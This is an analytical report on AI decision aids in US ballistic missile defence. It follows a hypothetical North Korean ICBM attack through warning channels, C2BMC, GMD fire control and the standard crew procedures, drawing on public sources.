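# AI decision aids in ballistic missile defence: command channels, standard procedures and the choice of response to a suspected nuclear missile

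## The scenario: one suspected nuclear missile heading for the United States

Ballistic missile defence aims to destroy a missile, or the warhead it has released, before the warhead reaches its target. The hardest missile to defend against is the intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that sends its warhead more than 5,500 km, mostly in unpowered flight through space. The United States has one system in service to protect its homeland against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD). It consists of 40 interceptor rockets in silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, four more at Vandenberg in California, and the radars and satellites that guide them. A network called C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications) links sensors, weapons and commanders. Nuclear retaliation uses a separate system, NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications), through which the president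 receives warning and can order the use of nuclear weapons.

People make the decisions in both systems, and they follow a standard procedure, a written and rehearsed sequence of checks, reports and orders. Armed forces are now experimenting with decision aids, programs that rank or propose options but do not give the order. Suppose a crew is working through its procedure against an incoming missile when an AI component proposes its own course of action, a complete option that specifies what to do, with which means, when and on whose order. Does this parallel proposal make the decision more reliable, and do people stay in control of it?

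This report works through both questions with one example. North Korea launches one ICBM towards Los Angeles, the crews start their procedure, and the parallel proposal appears before they finish. The example is based on public documents, but no country has ever fired an ICBM at the United States, and the parallel proposal is hypothetical.

### The missile and its flight

North Korea is the natural choice of attacker because the present American defence exists mainly to counter a North Korean attack. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, uses a single North Korean ICBM and a salvo of ten as its two baseline attacks, and rates current US capabilities as low against both. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs*, which argues for a far bigger system, cites a Defense Intelligence Agency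 projection that North Korea will have fifty ICBMs by 2035.

That bigger system is Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025, but it will not change the example soon. Its programme manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would focus on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack". Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that this stage could be the existing GMD with a few additions.

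An ICBM's flight has three phases. During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes in current designs, the engines burn and produce a bright, hot plume as the missile climbs. The example uses the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15, which the American Physical Society estimates burns for 289 seconds. North Korea's newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds.

After the engine stops, the missile releases its warhead, which coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes in the midcourse phase. With no air to slow them, the spent rocket stage, scraps of insulation and any balloon decoys travel along with the warhead. Picking the warhead out of this cloud is called discrimination. Because GMD can strike only in midcourse, discrimination is its central technical problem. In the terminal phase, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km and reaches its target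 less than a minute later.

### Why the warhead is only "suspected" to be nuclear

None of the sensors can show what is inside the warhead. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the missile's exhaust plume, and radars measure position, speed and the strength of the echo. A nuclear bomb and a dummy of the same shape and mass would give much the same readings.

The claim that the missile is nuclear is therefore an inference, though a strong one. The American Physical Society cites estimates that North Korea has produced enough material for 20 to 60 nuclear weapons, and it expects the country to use its inaccurate ICBMs against large targets such as cities. An expensive, inaccurate missile with a conventional warhead would be an odd choice for such targets. However, North Korea has not yet demonstrated a re-entry vehicle (the heat-proof shell around the warhead) on the path it would fly to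 the United States, so the warhead might fail on the way down. A defender can hardly count on that failure, because one explosion over a major city could kill a million people.

It may also be unclear at first whether the launch is an attack. North Korea tests its long-range missiles on steep paths that end near home. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2022 that one test missile flew for 71 minutes, climbed above 6,000 km and came down about 1,100 km away, off Japan's western coast. A missile aimed at Los Angeles would fly for less than half as long and stay far lower. In the first minute, though, both would look like a hot plume over North Korea. They become distinguishable as the missile's angle and speed show where it is going.

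Agencies have reacted differently to the same launch. After one North Korean test, the Federal Aviation Administration briefly stopped departures at some West Coast airports as a precaution, while NORAD, the US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, insisted it had issued no alert, as KVIA reported.

### The timeline in minutes

Estimates of the total flight time differ by several minutes. In iNFOnews' *Missile Defence 101*, an older wire story, the analyst Schiller expects a missile from North Korea to reach Seattle (8,000 km) or Los Angeles (9,000 km) in under 30 minutes, while another analyst, Wright, estimates 33 to 34 minutes for San Francisco. The American Physical Society gives about 40 minutes for the 11,000 km to Boston. Thirty minutes is a reasonable working figure for Los Angeles, towards the short end of the range.

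According to the American Physical Society, infrared satellites and forward-based radars report the launch within a minute. In a video by CSIS, a Washington think tank, about a hypothetical attack on the waters off Guam, the satellites detect the heat first and then cue the TPY-2 radars in Japan and South Korea, which track the missiles for perhaps six minutes. A ground radar also has to wait until the missile rises above its horizon, so the first radar track probably comes slightly after the satellite report.

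The predicted impact area keeps changing until the engine stops, because each second of thrust adds speed and therefore range. A Hwasong-15's engine stops just before minute 5.

Public accounts give the order of events, but a search found no published times for the first and last useful moments to fire. In the American Physical Society's sequence, long-range radars start to track the cloud of objects after the boost phase, and GMD launches interceptors using that track. So the first shot comes some time after minute 5.

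The latest time to launch an interceptor can be estimated from its speed. Its booster accelerates the kill vehicle (the homing device that rams the warhead) to about 7.2 km per second. If the meeting point is 2,000 km from the silo, the flight takes 2,000 ÷ 7.2 ≈ 278 seconds, or just over four and a half minutes. The collision has to happen before re-entry at about minute 29, so the interceptor must leave by about minute 24. This is a rough estimate, not an official deadline. The interceptor climbs slowly out of the silo, which makes the limit earlier, and a shorter flight from California could make it later.

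| Event | Minute after launch | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Launch detected | Within 1 | American Physical Society |
| First radar track | From about 1 | American Physical Society; order of sensors from CSIS |
| Engine stops | Just before 5 | Burn time in American Physical Society |
| Predicted impact area settles | From about 5 | Inference from the end of the burn |
| First useful shot | After 5 | Inference; no published minute found |
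| Parallel proposal appears | About 7 | Supposed for the example |
| Last useful shot | About 24 | Arithmetic, for a 2,000 km interceptor flight |
| Re-entry | About 29 | Terminal phase in American Physical Society |
| Impact | About 30 | Working figure within the analysts' range |

In theory that leaves 19 minutes for firing, but the usable window is shorter. An early shot relies on a short tracking history and poor discrimination, while waiting for better data may leave no time for another attempt if the shot misses.

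### Three decisions in half an hour

The first decision is whether this is an attack. A US Strategic Command instruction, analysed by the Nautilus Institute, requires missile warning to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, but nobody can have all four in the opening minutes. The main safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, should confirm an attack. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of NC3 for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a series of conference calls that bring in more senior people as the evidence gets stronger. It also notes that a report from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

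How to intercept the missile is a separate decision, made by the missile-defence crews and the commander who holds engagement authority, the right to order interceptors fired. They choose which object to aim at, which site to fire from, when to fire and how many interceptors to use. Firing by mistake wastes interceptors that cost about $70 million each, but failing to fire at a real missile could allow it to destroy a city.

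Only the president can order a nuclear response against North Korea. The order travels by voice down a chain of officers, and Breaking Defense (2025) points out that there is no nuclear button. Unlike the other two decisions, this one does not physically have to be made within the half hour. One warhead aimed at Los Angeles cannot destroy the American submarines, bombers and missile silos, so a president could wait for the impact and retaliate the next day. Hays examines a different case, a large Russian first strike, in which waiting puts the retaliatory forces at risk. He adds that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would retaliate on warning, after the first detonations or later still. With a single missile, the pressure to decide on retaliation within the half hour is therefore mostly human and political, but it is still real because the president will be on the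 call while the interceptors fly.

### Four kinds of software that go by the name of AI

A program that helps with one of these decisions may be useless or dangerous for another, and the term "AI" doesn't distinguish between such programs. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about military AI should always name the specific system, because a criticism of one type often does not apply to another. Four types of system matter in this example.

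Fixed rules are the oldest type of decision aid. A programmer writes down conditions and consequences, such as "if two kinds of sensor report the same launch and the predicted impact area lies in the United States, raise the alarm". The same input always gives the same output, and an inspector can read every step, but the rules give no sensible answer in cases the programmer did not foresee. Wood and colleagues recount that military decision support has used elaborate decision trees of this sort since the 1970s. The definition of AI they adopt requires a system to learn from data, which excludes hand-written rules, although such rules are often called AI in procurement and marketing.

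Developers train a classifier on correctly labelled radar or infrared recordings, using a process that adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Given a new object, the classifier returns a score, such as 0.8 for "warhead". The score is useful only if the object resembles the training data. This is a problem in the scenario because the American Physical Society considers it unlikely that the defence would have detailed prior information about an attacker's decoys.

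An optimiser takes a goal, a list of means and a set of limits, and searches for the combination of means that best meets the goal within those limits. *Agent-Based Decision Making for Integrated Air Defense System* (2019) presents air defence software of this type. It covers threat assessment and weapon allocation, and uses heuristic search (a search that follows promising leads instead of trying everything). Against an ICBM, an optimiser could compare silos, launch times and aim points far faster than a person, but it would not check whether the probabilities it was given were accurate.

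Finally, a language model learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. It can draft a briefing, answer a question or describe a course of action in ordinary sentences. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026), a paper with authors from South Korea's defence ministry and defence research agency, cites CoA-GPT, a research system that uses a language model to develop courses of action. A language model's errors can be as fluent as its correct answers, so a crew with only minutes to act will find them hard to notice.

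Real products mix these types. The software company Palantir claims that its MetaConstellation platform combines trained image recognition, alerts that follow user-written rules, and an interface for questions in plain English. The parallel proposal in the example also mixes them. A classifier scores the objects in the cloud, an optimiser chooses the shots, and a language model writes the explanation. If the classifier mistakes a decoy for the warhead, the optimiser will plan an effective attack on the decoy and the language model will explain that plan clearly.

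The scenario has the proposal arrive at minute 7 because the long-range track is new, the crew has not finished its own recommendation, and a person still has time to read the proposal and reject it. Before the missile's engine stops, the impact area is not settled, so there is nothing worth optimising. Once the crew has fired, the proposal can no longer affect the first shots.

### How close this comes to anything published or in service

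A search found no published version of the full vignette, which combines C2BMC, a crew following its standard procedure and a parallel AI proposal. The closest match is a question that the Pentagon put to Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story in which a defence official recalled a meeting that January. According to the official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an ICBM launched at the United States, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in effect answered "call us". Anthropic denies this, according to We Got This Covered's *Pentagon accuses Anthropic CEO of a 'God Complex'*.

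Even the outline of the question is in dispute. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, places the exchange in early December and has hypersonic missiles instead of the ICBM. SecurityWeek reported that the technology chief, Emil Michael, has since used another version, with 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. The type of missile matters because a 90-second limit is a case for letting the machine act by itself, while the half hour available with an ICBM allows a person to approve each step. An argument based on the 90-second case therefore does not carry over to the ICBM.

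The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 and Strategic Stability Risks and Opportunities* (2025) describes a one-day, scenario-driven workshop in Washington with more than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society participants. The workshop was about AI within nuclear command and control, not advice to interceptor crews.

Brief searches of public sources found no document showing that C2BMC has a component in service that recommends courses of action against an ICBM. The searches did not cover the Missile Defense Agency's budget and test reports, where such a component would most likely appear, so its absence is not established. Elsewhere in the US military, software that generates courses of action exists as an experiment. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes Air Force wargames in 2025 in which two vendors' systems produced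 and ranked more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battle problems in an hour. Those trials fed the Air Force's own battle network and did not involve C2BMC.

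## The command and control channels that carry the track and the orders

A command channel is a path for reports or orders, with a source, a receiver, and an authority that allows the receiver to act on what arrives. Because authority is part of the channel, two officers watching the same radar data are on different channels if one can only redirect a radar and the other can order interceptors fired.

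Data about the missile in the example travels through three channels: the warning channel to NORAD and the national leadership, the C2BMC network, and the fire-control channel to the GMD interceptors, first in their silos and later in flight. These channels mostly carry track data. A track is a running estimate of an object's position, speed and direction, and it improves as new measurements come in.

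### The warning channel to NORAD and the president

The infrared satellite that first detects the Hwasong-15's plume belongs to the Space-Based Infrared System, which the Space Force operates along with five early-warning radars. Officers at NORAD use reports from such sensors to assess whether North America is under attack, and their assessment reaches the president through the conference calls.

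This channel carries NORAD's judgement to people who need to know that a missile is coming, roughly where it will land and how confident NORAD is. They don't need a position accurate enough to steer an interceptor.

The retired general John Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, distinguishes two terms that people often confuse. Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. NC3 is the means of carrying out those functions, including buildings, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The missile in the example first falls under the monitoring function of NC2, and it falls under decision-making only if the president considers a nuclear response.

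Referring to a single warning channel is a simplification. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. There is little public information on how data passes between them, or on the exact connections between NORAD's warning system and C2BMC.

### What C2BMC does

*Missile Defense System (MDS)* is the fiscal 2025 assessment by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which judges weapons independently of the programmes that buy them. Four of the jobs the assessment lists for C2BMC are relevant here.

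Long before any launch, staff use a program called the planner to work out how to use the available sensors and weapons against different threats. DOT&E distinguishes this deliberate planning from dynamic planning, which adjusts the arrangements as events unfold. GMD's silos cannot move, so most of the possible adjustments in the example are to the radars.

C2BMC also gives commanders a shared picture of the battle. It connects 33 sites, according to Breaking Defense's *MDA launches missile defense battle management upgrade*. Lockheed Martin, which leads the team that builds the network, claims in *Command Control Battle Management Communications (C2BMC)* that the system has more than 48,000 miles of communication lines and has operated continuously since 2004.

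Sensor tasking means telling a radar where to look. C2BMC does this for two types of radar, the transportable TPY-2 when deployed forward and the Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) at Clear, Alaska. A companion system, BOA, combines the satellites' infrared observations into tracks and sends them to C2BMC. In the example, C2BMC uses such a track to point a TPY-2 in Japan at the right patch of sky, so the radar can concentrate its energy there instead of searching widely. Once the missile leaves that radar's view, C2BMC can direct LRDR to the region where the warhead and accompanying debris should appear.

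These handovers are the main reason for having a network, since no single sensor can follow an ICBM from launch to impact. C2BMC also passes tracks to weapons whose own radars have not yet found the target. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *A Discussion On Missile Defense Transcript* (2025), a Missile Defense Agency official describes a test in which a prototype satellite tracked a hypersonic target, C2BMC sent the data to an Aegis warship, and the ship's weapon system carried out a simulated engagement.

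C2BMC has also been used in combat, though against shorter-range missiles. Lieutenant General Heath Collins (2026), who directs the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that C2BMC had enabled Aegis ships, THAAD batteries and Israeli systems in the Middle East to engage targets far beyond the range of their own radars. DOT&E makes a more restrained claim about the same period, reporting that C2BMC "relayed threat information between assets in stressing scenarios".

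### GMD's own software computes the shot

A firing solution specifies where an interceptor can meet the warhead, which silo it should leave from and when. C2BMC supplies data for this calculation, but GMD's own fire-control software performs it. The public descriptions don't use the phrase "firing solution", but they agree on this division of labour. General Collins lists engagement planning, giving interceptors their tasks at launch and sending them updates in flight among the duties of GMD's ground system. The missile-defence analyst Tom Karako told Breaking Defense that American missile defence is a collection of systems, "each with their own fire control loops". C2BMC gives these systems common data formats so they can exchange information. Each weapon system can still work without the network, but with fewer sensors.

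CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* makes it possible to follow the process from track to interceptor:

1. GMD fire control receives sensor data over military communications satellites. It can also take in data through C2BMC, which adds radars such as the TPY-2 and the SPY-1 on Aegis ships.
2. The software combines this data into a picture of the battle and shows the crew the condition of each interceptor.
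3. The crew uses both to plan the engagement and to support the decision to launch.
4. After launch, the software sends new targeting data through one of six ground terminals to the kill vehicle.
5. Near the target, the kill vehicle switches to its own sensors and steers itself into the warhead.

The Missile Defense Agency tested the link between the network and the weapon in June 2025. LRDR tracked a target representing an ICBM and reported it to C2BMC, which sent the data to GMD. GMD then simulated an intercept. DOT&E counts this as a new capability, but no interceptor flew. The agency followed a test plan approved by DOT&E, but DOT&E did not observe the test.

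GMD's software continues to change. According to CSIS, a version delivered by 2019 improved the tracking of salvos and updated the threat databases. More recently, General Collins reported a change that lets an interceptor burn only two of its three booster stages. He said this increases the battlespace, the range of times and places at which an interception is possible. The last useful shot may therefore come later than the estimated minute 24.

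This division of labour determines where the parallel proposal could come from. An AI component inside C2BMC would have the widest view of the sensors, but it would need data from GMD on which interceptors were ready. Inside GMD fire control, it would have the interceptor data, but it might share the faults of the official calculation running beside it. The example assumes that the proposal comes from C2BMC and reaches the GMD crew on a separate screen. The crew can read it, but it carries no authority, and nothing launches unless they act through the ordinary fire-control channel.

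### Shared sensors and separate orders

The three channels overlap most at the sensors. DOT&E counts the infrared satellites and early-warning radars as parts of the missile-defence system, and NORAD also relies on them for warning. An error in a satellite's report could therefore enter both the warning assessment and the engagement plan.

| Channel | Main sources | Receivers | What the receivers may do |
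|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Infrared satellites and early-warning radars | NORAD, then the president and senior officials | NORAD assesses the attack; only the president can order a nuclear response |
| C2BMC | Missile-defence radars and satellite tracks | Commanders and weapon systems | Commanders can redirect certain radars and adjust plans |
| GMD fire control | Sensor data, some of it through C2BMC | GMD crew, then the interceptors | The crew launches on the order of whoever holds engagement authority |

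Software inside a sensor can spread an error in the same way. The Missile Defense Agency has added a function called Advanced Object Classification to the early-warning radar at Clear. General Collins calls its 2025 test a "huge success" and plans to extend the function to the other early-warning radars. He does not say whether it uses machine learning. Either way, the radar classifies objects before its data reaches C2BMC, so a decision aid there would start from that classification.

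HigherGov's *Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control, Battle Management and Communications (C2BMC)*, a digest of the agency's budget documents, lists national leaders among the people who use C2BMC to monitor missile threats. One officer commands both NORAD, which assesses the warning, and US Northern Command, which operates GMD. Senior people can therefore learn about the same missile through both the warning system and the missile-defence network.

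An order to launch a GMD interceptor goes through fire control, and a nuclear order goes separately through NC3. Nothing in the public descriptions suggests that a C2BMC message can release a nuclear weapon, or that a crew member at Fort Greely could send a nuclear order.

Information passes between NC3 and neighbouring systems more easily than authority does. Shanahan argues that official definitions leave out a "staggering number" of sensors and networks that lie outside NC3 but feed, or could feed, into it. Writing in September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. But he considered indirect use in neighbouring systems "all but certain", and warned that leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were seeing. The parallel proposal is an example of indirect use, because it is formally outside NC3 but an officer who has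 read it may speak on the president's conference call.

### The fielded software and its planned successor

C2BMC's developers release its software in versions called spirals. According to HigherGov, Spiral 8.2 improved homeland defence, 8.2-3 extended the defence of Europe and 8.2-5 connected LRDR. DOT&E reports that testers examined Spiral 8.2-5.1 in its Northern Command configuration in October 2024. This is the latest version that these documents link to US homeland defence.

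The next stage is C2BMC-Next, a contract with Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.1 billion. Defense Daily gives the ordering period as May 2024 to April 2029, with an option to continue until April 2034. The first three orders came to about $847 million:

- $490 million for managing the enterprise and its services
- $322 million for what the announcement calls product execution
- $34 million for developing mission software

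Mission software accounts for only about 4 per cent of the first orders. Some software work may fall under the other headings, but most of this money does not go towards a new AI adviser.

The contract's aims nevertheless include AI. Breaking Defense reports that Lockheed Martin wants to add algorithms "to detect, track, target, engage and assess emerging threats", and to calculate responses that protect as many people as possible. Calculating responses in this way comes close to the parallel proposal. It is still a vendor's goal, and there is no published sign that any component has been fielded.

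The C2BMC planner may be a more specific place to introduce an AI decision aid. Defense Daily's *MDA Seeks Information For New C2BMC Planner* reports that the Missile Defense Agency is asking industry how to improve and modernise it. Since the planner already helps users match defences to threat scenarios, a tool that generates courses of action would fit naturally there. The agency is still doing market research, though, so crews are a long way from using a finished product.

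The agency's budget book provides further evidence. The Missile Defense Agency (2025) requested $634.2 million for C2BMC in fiscal 2026, compared with $551.8 million in fiscal 2025, an increase of 15 per cent. It explains the growth in development costs by three tasks:

- starting to connect Golden Dome capabilities to the existing system
- preparing for the Next Generation Interceptor, the planned replacement for today's GMD interceptors
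- modernising the network's infrastructure, for which it sets aside $54.1 million

HigherGov gives a larger total for the same year, $1,067.2 million. The agency's figure covers only discretionary money, which Congress grants through its annual spending bills. The gap of exactly $433 million is probably mandatory money, which the Pentagon requested outside those bills, but HigherGov does not explain the difference.

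None of the development contracts in the agency's C2BMC cost table mentions AI. The closest is a line for upgrading "Battle Management Decision Aids, Planners and Algorithms", which is part of the defence of Guam. The agency spent $0.7 million on it before fiscal 2024 and budgeted nothing for it in the next three years. The contract titles are short and may leave out AI work, and the table also includes a classified programme that received $87.9 million in earlier years. Still, the budget documents do not show a fielded AI adviser for homeland defence.

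Officials describe more ambitious uses of AI. General Collins told Congress that his agency is "embedding Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning across the kill web", his term for the connected sensors and weapons. He said this improves the allocation of weapons, especially against large raids that arrive in waves. He named no component that does this for GMD. The fielded tools he described are two applications that report the condition of missile-defence equipment and predict maintenance needs. The case for automated weapon allocation is also weaker for a single ICBM, because there are far fewer sensible ways to assign weapons than in a mass raid.

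### What testers know about reliability and cyber attack

No public figure exists for how often C2BMC fails or delivers a wrong or late track. DOT&E reports that C2BMC takes part in every system-level ground and flight test, but publishes no failure rate. It reserved further findings for a classified report due in February 2026. Brief searches also found no recent Government Accountability Office report with a reliability figure for C2BMC.

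General Collins claims that the GMD weapon system maintained "100%" availability during its recent upgrades. Availability means that the equipment is ready for use, so a commander cannot infer from it that the network will combine tracks correctly during an attack. The claim also covers only GMD, not C2BMC.

The public evidence on cyber security is more worrying. In October 2024, testers carried out a cooperative search for weaknesses and a simulated attack on C2BMC and LRDR. DOT&E observed the work, but the public report does not give the results. DOT&E judges more broadly that the missile-defence system has an "extensive cyber-attack surface" that nobody has rigorously tested as a whole under realistic conditions. A component can pass its own test and still send false data to the next one, so DOT&E wants tests of several components together, with their operators. The Missile Defense Agency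 has struggled to keep such tests at their planned size, which DOT&E attributes to delays in other tests, unavailable equipment and components that the agency later judged impossible to test in their current form.

Simulation cannot fill the gap yet. The agency was developing a digital model of the entire system, but withdrew funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the following year. DOT&E concludes that nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. Developers adding an AI component to C2BMC would also lack an accredited model of the whole system in which to test the component's advice when sensors fail or an attacker feeds in false tracks.

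### Golden Dome's command software

Golden Dome may eventually change this division of labour. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who leads the Army's missile-defence command, describes the goal in Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) as "any sensor, best shooter, right C2", where C2 means command and control. Today's air-defence units usually come as packages, each with its own sensor, interceptor and command post. Under the new plan, a radar from one package could support an interceptor from another. A person or a program would then have to choose the best shooter, so a recommendation that is optional in the example could become a routine step.

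The Golden Dome office has set up a consortium of nine vendors to guide the development of its command network, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). General Collins says his agency will "build upon C2BMC" to create a more open system, and that C2BMC will provide secure communication links for all new sites. The agency's budget also describes C2BMC as the way to connect Golden Dome to existing defences. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's deputy head, told DefenseScoop that the design connects things differently without disturbing the armed services' established programmes. These statements suggest that the new network will be a layer that uses C2BMC, at least at first, but they leave open whether the new software will eventually replace it.

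Golden Dome held its first two large tests in 2026, one of them in June at White Sands in New Mexico. Gibson said they were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest distances the programme's officials had tried. General Guetlein called the tests very promising but gave few details. Without published measures of success, outsiders cannot tell whether the software found the right weapon, how quickly it did so or how often a person had to correct it.

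SpaceX, Turion Space and General Dynamics Mission Systems are among the companies that failed to advance in a US competition for software to manage armed satellites, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by UA.News in *SpaceX exits Golden Dome software competition in the US*. SpaceX is still involved in the separate software for the wider Golden Dome shield.

The operating rules are also unfinished. A task force of about 100 people under Northern Command has held planning sessions since February 2026, with some 300 participants from government and industry, to work out how crews would use Golden Dome. Its deputy commander, Colonel Kevin Stonerook, told Military Times that "there's a lot we still have to figure out". Defense Daily reports that the task force aims to have initial cyber protection in place by the end of 2026, including software that passively monitors for unusual activity.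 In MeriTalk's *Golden Dome Technologies Could Reshape US Missile Defense, Retired General Says*, Sean Gainey, a retired general who used to lead the Army's missile-defence command, welcomes the move to open software but warns that the military will have to protect it against persistent cyber attacks and maintain it without overloading its staff.

The Pentagon wants to field an early version by the end of 2027, but the schedule may depend on funding. For fiscal 2027 it requested $17.5 billion for Golden Dome through a budget reconciliation bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority. The ordinary budget request includes only about $400 million for the project, according to Military Times. The bill is part of a much larger dispute, since the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, put $350 billion of its $1,450 billion request into mandatory funding.

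Defense Daily reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to pursue the bill whatever the result of the midterm elections. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, sees no path for it before the new Congress takes office, according to a later item there. Gibson's larger tests depend on fiscal 2027 money, so a long delay would postpone them and leave C2BMC and GMD's own fire control to handle an attack like the one in the example.

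## The standard procedure, from the first detection to the order to fire

A standard procedure fixes in advance what each person does when a report arrives on one of these channels. Commanders, lawyers and engineers write it in calm times, when they can spend months debating a case that a crew would have minutes to handle. This leaves the crew with fewer questions to settle during an attack. The procedure also lets people know what to expect from each other. An officer in Colorado can act on a report from Alaska without asking how the soldiers there arrived at it, because both crews have rehearsed the same steps. However, the procedure only covers cases that its writers imagined beforehand.

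The standard procedure sets out who checks an algorithm's result, who asks whether the rules of engagement allow a shot, and who passes on the answer. It is distinct from the rules, plans and programs around it. Rules of engagement define the circumstances in which a crew may fire. A war plan sets aims and assigns forces to them, for example by specifying which places to defend and which command supports which. An algorithm turns data into a result, such as the point where an interceptor can meet a warhead.

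According to the GMD crews' manual, the Department of the Army's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense Operations* (2019), US Northern Command defines the engagement criteria, the conditions that must hold before anyone releases an interceptor. Planners load a battle plan into the fire-control software long before a launch, including the area to defend and limits on the use of interceptors. Before their shift begins, crew members must also know the commander's intent, meaning what the commander wants the defence to achieve, because nobody will have time to explain it later. They qualify first as individuals, then as a crew, and then in increasingly difficult crew exercises.

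### From a heat signal to an attack assessment

The most detailed public description of the warning procedure comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page order that US Strategic Command issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted copy in 2018. Its director, Peter Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, works through the text. (He is not the Hays who wrote the NC3 study for the Federation of American Scientists.)

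Strategic Command divides the work into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means recognising a launch against a background that includes the aurora, solar glare and known satellites. Discrimination means using a launch's location and direction to judge whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Missile-defence crews use "discrimination" for a separate task, picking out a warhead among decoys. Notification means telling the command centres who launched what, when and from where, by data link or by voice.

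A sensor that reports every warm spot will rarely miss a missile but will raise constant false alarms, while a stricter one will miss some launches. Strategic Command accepts that it can adjust this balance but never eliminate false reports, and it sets the balance differently for different users. The theatre warning system, which serves regional commands, puts speed first and tolerates more false reports because troops near a launch site have only minutes to react. The strategic system, which informs the president, has to give unambiguous warnings. The two systems share satellites and ground stations, so a fault in this equipment can affect both.

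Most of the work is routine. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado process the satellite data, and Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift. The crews therefore practise on real rockets every day, almost none of which threaten North America.

The Hwasong-15 in the example would probably trigger both systems, because in its first minute it could be heading for South Korea or Japan as easily as for California. On the theatre side, the first unit to detect the missile opens a conference call named First Detect First Report. The unit gives its call sign and tells listeners to stand by for a launch report. It then states whether there is one launch or several, the country of origin and, if the regional command wants it, the areas at risk. It asks each participant to acknowledge. If one doesn't answer, the unit says "Nothing Heard" and moves on to the next. The Missile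 Warning Center at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado determines whether the data is real or false and sums up for everyone.

In peacetime, a theatre operator must take two separate actions to send a launch message, such as entering the release command twice. The same operator performs both actions, so this is not a two-person rule. It guards against accidental release, but not against release by an operator who mistakenly believes that a missile is coming. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action. The wording that Hayes quotes applies only to the theatre system, so it is not evidence of how officers release a strategic warning.

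Strategic Command also lists the errors it expects. Operators might report a launch that never happened, report one missile under two track numbers, or confuse a regional missile with a strategic one. They might also fail to report a real launch, which Strategic Command calls "mission failure". An operator who has sent a false report must cancel it immediately, by data message and on the conference call. If faulty equipment keeps producing errors, the unit can stop sending data until it has fixed the problem. These rules reduce how long a false report goes uncorrected, but somebody may still act on it before the cancellation arrives.

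Equipment failures have their own procedures. The strategic system sends each message over two lines, a fast one and a slower one built to survive an attack, and software deletes the duplicate so that nobody counts one missile twice. If the data lines or the Cheyenne Mountain computers fail, sensor crews read their data aloud in a fixed format called "voice tell".

Dual phenomenology guards against false alarms because what triggers one on an infrared satellite rarely triggers one on a radar. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume, but it doesn't produce a radar echo moving at the speed of a missile. A second satellite at another angle helps to locate the missile and track it in three dimensions. But it protects less well against false alarms than a radar does, because both satellites sense heat and the same software fault could affect them both.

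This protection has gaps. Strategic Command rates a type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area, so up to a quarter of the area may not be covered. The infrared and radar evidence also has to stay separate until someone has compared the two. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, assume that AI will merge data from different sensors to reduce false alarms and confirm threats faster. If officers saw only the merged result, they couldn't tell whether infrared and radar had agreed independently.

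Once the sensors have confirmed the launch, the commander of NORAD assesses whether it is an attack on North America. A NORAD team called the Missile and Space Domain compares the reports and makes a recommendation. Strategic Command takes over if the responsible command cannot make the assessment. According to the Department of the Army's *Army Global Missile Defense Operations* (2023), commanders use a positive attack assessment to direct active defences, such as interception, and passive ones, such as dispersing forces.

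The same NORAD team takes part in the conferences that bring in national leaders, called the National Event and National Threat conferences in the instruction. Hayes gives little detail about who speaks or how long the conferences take, but he cites a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School thesis with counts of how many alarms reached each level of conference. As Cold War tension rose in the early 1980s, officers held more than twice as many routine conferences on missile launches as in the late 1970s, and four times as many to evaluate possible threats. Only six events were escalated to a threat assessment conference. No comparable figures are public for recent years.

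Hayes objects that the instruction constantly requires "unambiguous" information. Information usually arrives incomplete, and he calls procedures that assume otherwise "misleading if not delusional". The example is a fairly favourable case, because by minute 5 or 6 officers would probably have data from two kinds of sensor and a clear trajectory.

### From the assessment to permission to fire

Ten soldiers in two crews of five are on duty for GMD at any time, as Breaking Defense reported in 2022. The crew at Schriever in Colorado advises Northern Command and directs the fight, while the crew at Fort Greely, beside the silos, conducts the engagement. If one site fails, the other can run the whole mission.

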